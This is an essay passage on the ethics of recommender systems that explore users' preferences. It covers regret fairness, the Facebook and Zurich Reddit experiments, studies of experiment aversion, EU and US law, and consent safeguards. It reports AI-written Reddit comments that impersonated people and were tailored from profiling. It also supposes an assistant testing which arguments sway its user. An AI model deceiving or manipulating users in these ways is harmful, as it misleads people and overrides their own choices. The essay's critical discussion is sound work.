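| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
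| Fair sharing | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

The rule that minimizes total regret gives group B a gain of 69.2 from learning together and group C only 7.6. Fair sharing more than triples group C's gain, to 24.6, and lowers the total gain by 0.8%. But group B's regret rises from 5.6 to 25.4, so its patients would receive more wrong doses. These figures are calculated from records in which doctors had already found each patient's correct dose, and no patient was treated by either rule. Baek and Farias leave it to people who know the application to decide whether the unequal split is wrong.

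Raghavan and colleagues show that a minority can be worse off because the system has more data. In their example, a navigation service sends people over one of two bridges. Of every 10,000 users, 9,500 belong to the majority and can use only the top bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, 475 can use only the bottom bridge and 25 can use either. The optimistic method LinUCB soon has good estimates for the top bridge, so it sends those 25 over the bottom bridge to collect more data there. The majority's data therefore hurt the minority if the top bridge is faster and help if the bottom one is. No method can do about as well in every case as the better of the two results, with and without the majority's data.

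The example proves that such harm is possible, but the harm it shows is small. In Raghavan and colleagues' setup, the gap between the bridges shrinks as the number of users grows. With a million users, the gap is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 2,500 people have a choice of bridge, so the minority loses at most about 2.5 points in total. Baek and Farias call the example somewhat pathological and point out that the harm disappears in the long run if the gap stays fixed. Raghavan and colleagues also prove that if people's circumstances vary enough, a greedy system serves the minority nearly as well as any method could. In that case, nobody has to bear the burden of deliberate exploration.

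### Facebook and Reddit

The best-known dispute about experiments on users concerns a fixed experiment, not an exploring system. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week, Facebook showed some of them fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, and the opposite happened in the other group. The changes were about one word in a thousand or less.

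The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and many critics disagreed. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) traces much of the wider criticism of platform experiments to this study. Facebook's ordinary ranking system also determined which emotions people saw, without asking them. But the experiment removed cheerful posts to find out whether people would become gloomier, and someone could reasonably object to that even if Facebook had done it to every user.

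In April 2025, the moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there for months. The forum's 3.8 million members invite others to challenge their opinions. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers used a second language model to infer each target's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts so they could tailor the comments. The forum's rules banned bots and required people to disclose AI-written comments.

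The researchers argued that the study was low-risk and that malicious actors could already do the same thing. A university ethics committee had advised them to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

The Reddit study was about persuasion, and an assistant could also explore which arguments or tones of voice work best on its user. It would then be learning how to change the user's choices instead of learning what the user wants. If it recorded the changed choices as preferences, it would create a new self-confirming loop. Permission to try unfamiliar music does not cover this kind of exploration.

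Less famous experiments can affect people's income. Law in Action's *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* cites research on platforms that tested different ways of scoring freelancers' work, which changed their ratings and how much work they received.

### Whether people object to experiments as such

Psychologists disagree about whether such protests are objections to experimenting itself or to the particular things tried. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that he prints it on every doctor's badge, others that he puts up posters, and others that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works better. On a scale from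 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badge scored 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

Meyer and colleagues found smaller differences in six of seven other areas, including genetic testing and retirement plans, and no difference in the seventh, basic income. People also objected when a doctor compared two approved drugs called only "A" and "B", even though they had no reason to prefer either. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about a randomised test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made the same complaint, although that policy was also untested and imposed on everyone.

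In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argue that most of these results have a simpler explanation. Suppose that 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts. A dessert containing only one of these ingredients is unacceptable to 30% of people, but an experiment that randomly assigns people one of the two desserts is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. The experiment should therefore be compared with the policy that each person likes less.

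Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate this comparison because Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one policy. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies, measured how closely the two ratings were related, and used this to pair up the original answers. Over seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments scored an average of 3.48 and the less popular policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. It remained in the other two scenarios, about the hospital and the two drugs. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to the wording, since only the descriptions of the experiments mention that the director is withholding a second way to save lives, or that the doctor is unsure what to prescribe.

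Meyer and colleagues answered in *Reply to Mislavsky et al* (2019) that their critics' own research covered only low-stakes experiments by companies. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues had the same people judge both the policies and the experiment, and some objected to an experiment even though they approved of everything in it. Mazar and colleagues repeated the original study, tried six variations, and concluded that aversion to experiments is neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the direct repetition succeeded perfectly and that the variations changed too many things at once.

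The evidence supports an aversion to experiments in some medical settings, but little or none in many everyday ones. A music service that explores among decent songs can probably expect few complaints, whereas a health service should expect them even when both options are good. The studies may understate objections to exploration, though, because their participants had no strong reason to think one option was worse, while an exploring system often picks an option it estimates to be worse.

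The 18% and the 1% are hard to reconcile, because a greedy assistant also acts on an untested guess without asking the user. Meyer told Nautilus that she would rather live under policies based on evidence than ones based on the intuitions of whoever runs a company or hospital. One could equally conclude that people should have more say over both.

### What the law covers

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations. If they offer several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and assess the risks their recommender systems create. These rules don't require platforms to ask users' permission before exploring their preferences.

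The EU's AI Act of 2024 is stricter about testing high-risk AI systems, such as those for credit scoring or hiring, in real-world conditions before they go on the market. With narrow exceptions for law enforcement, participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and the testers must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A music recommender is not high-risk under the Act. The testing rules are also written for tests before release, whereas an exploring system keeps experimenting afterwards. Polonioli and colleagues suggest that European anti-discrimination law could also apply to some company experiments, which might matter if exploration burdened one ethnic group more than others.

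The main research-ethics regulation in the United States, the Common Rule, applies to research on people that federal agencies carry out or fund. It generally requires approval by an institutional review board and informed consent. It usually does not cover experiments that a company pays for itself, although separate federal rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so an assistant that plays B to find out what one listener likes is not doing research in this sense. Meyer and colleagues note that even hospital studies like the one with the checklist often count as "quality improvement" and so are not covered.

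University researchers don't always ask users for consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* (2024) describes an experiment in six countries that used Meta's A/B testing tool to compare advertisements for COVID-19 vaccination. An institutional review board (IRB) at the University of Texas at Austin ruled it exempt, and the researchers did not seek consent because they saw only totals, not individual data. That protects people's privacy but gives them no choice about taking part. Polonioli and colleagues also cite legal scholar James Grimmelmann's warning about "IRB laundering", in which academics avoid review by leaving the experiment to a corporate partner.

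### Letting people opt in

Since the law leaves most everyday exploration to companies, users' protection depends largely on the safeguards those companies choose. The most direct safeguard is to explore only when the user agrees. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested this approach at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Their system, RED-REC, shows a button after someone has scrolled through about 20 posts. If they tap it, the AI describes their feed, for example as 75% food and fashion, and offers a few new directions, including a complete surprise. It asks at most one follow-up question, then replaces 20% to 30% of the posts at each refresh.

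In a laboratory study with 28 people, half used this system and half used an ordinary chat panel that waited for them to type. During 15 minutes of browsing, the first group looked at an average of 7.4 categories of post and the second at 4.1. Only half of the second group opened the panel in the first five minutes, and some later explained that they hadn't known what to say. In an earlier study with 12 people, nine preferred an AI that spoke up after a few minutes to one that waited for a request or one that commented constantly.

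The two groups felt about equally in control, with scores of 5.14 and 4.89 out of 7. But with only 14 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.8, so a noticeable loss of control is still possible. The researchers also deliberately filled the feeds with just two or three topics, which made the feeds easy to improve. And people may look at more categories without liking them. The study is stronger evidence that people will accept an invitation to explore than that they will discover lasting preferences.

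An opt-in works for hidden preferences because the listener can agree to hear unfamiliar genres without knowing that they would love genre B. But the people who most need exploration may not sign up. On MovieLens, users with narrow tastes adjusted the variety slider less than once on average.

Opting in also makes the results harder to interpret. Milli and colleagues ran four large comparisons on Twitter between randomised experiments and estimates based on users who had chosen a feature for themselves. The estimates from self-selected users were poor every time, even after statistical corrections, and had the wrong sign in all but one case. A service can avoid this problem by randomising among people who opt in, but it then learns only about volunteers.

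### Labels, limits and review

Labelling a song "outside your usual taste" tells the listener that it is a trial and not the assistant's best guess. But the label may make the listener skip the song or enjoy it less, and the system would wrongly record that as a dislike of the song. A general notice that about one song in 20 is an experiment avoids most of this bias. That is enough for music, but someone who might act on medical or financial advice needs to know whether that particular suggestion is a trial.

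The service could also explain the experiment afterwards. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (2022) recommends seeking consent for sensitive topics, or debriefing people at the end if telling them in advance would spoil the experiment. Zong and Matias (2022), in *Bartleby*, link the lack of consent and debriefing in online research to widespread public distrust. But debriefing comes too late to prevent harm, so it suits only trials that were safe to begin with. Rethinking Clinical Trials reports a simpler idea for medicine, telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out.

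Limits on experiments protect people who never read the notices. The designer can exclude dangerous options, as in the nut allergy example, and cap how much each person may lose. A stricter limit would allow a trial without specific consent only if it is worthwhile for the person involved, ignoring any benefit to others. The service would then play A for the listener with one evening left. It would also learn more slowly about new songs, which would leave later listeners worse off.

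People should also be able to undo a trial easily. A skip button ends a bad trial, but the assistant should also let the listener delete what it inferred from the trial, since inferences from one bad evening can start a self-confirming loop. Deleting them can't reverse some effects, such as a taste created by repeated exposure or money a client has already lost.

Independent reviewers can approve the rules an exploring system follows, including which options it may try, how often, on whom and when it must stop, even though they can't approve every choice it makes. If the system records the probability of each choice, as it must for inverse-probability weighting, reviewers can later check how often each group received an option that looked worse at the time. Polonioli and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for an independent user advocacy board that would hear complaints about unethical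 experiments. Such a board would also need the power to stop an experiment, which the Zurich committee lacked.
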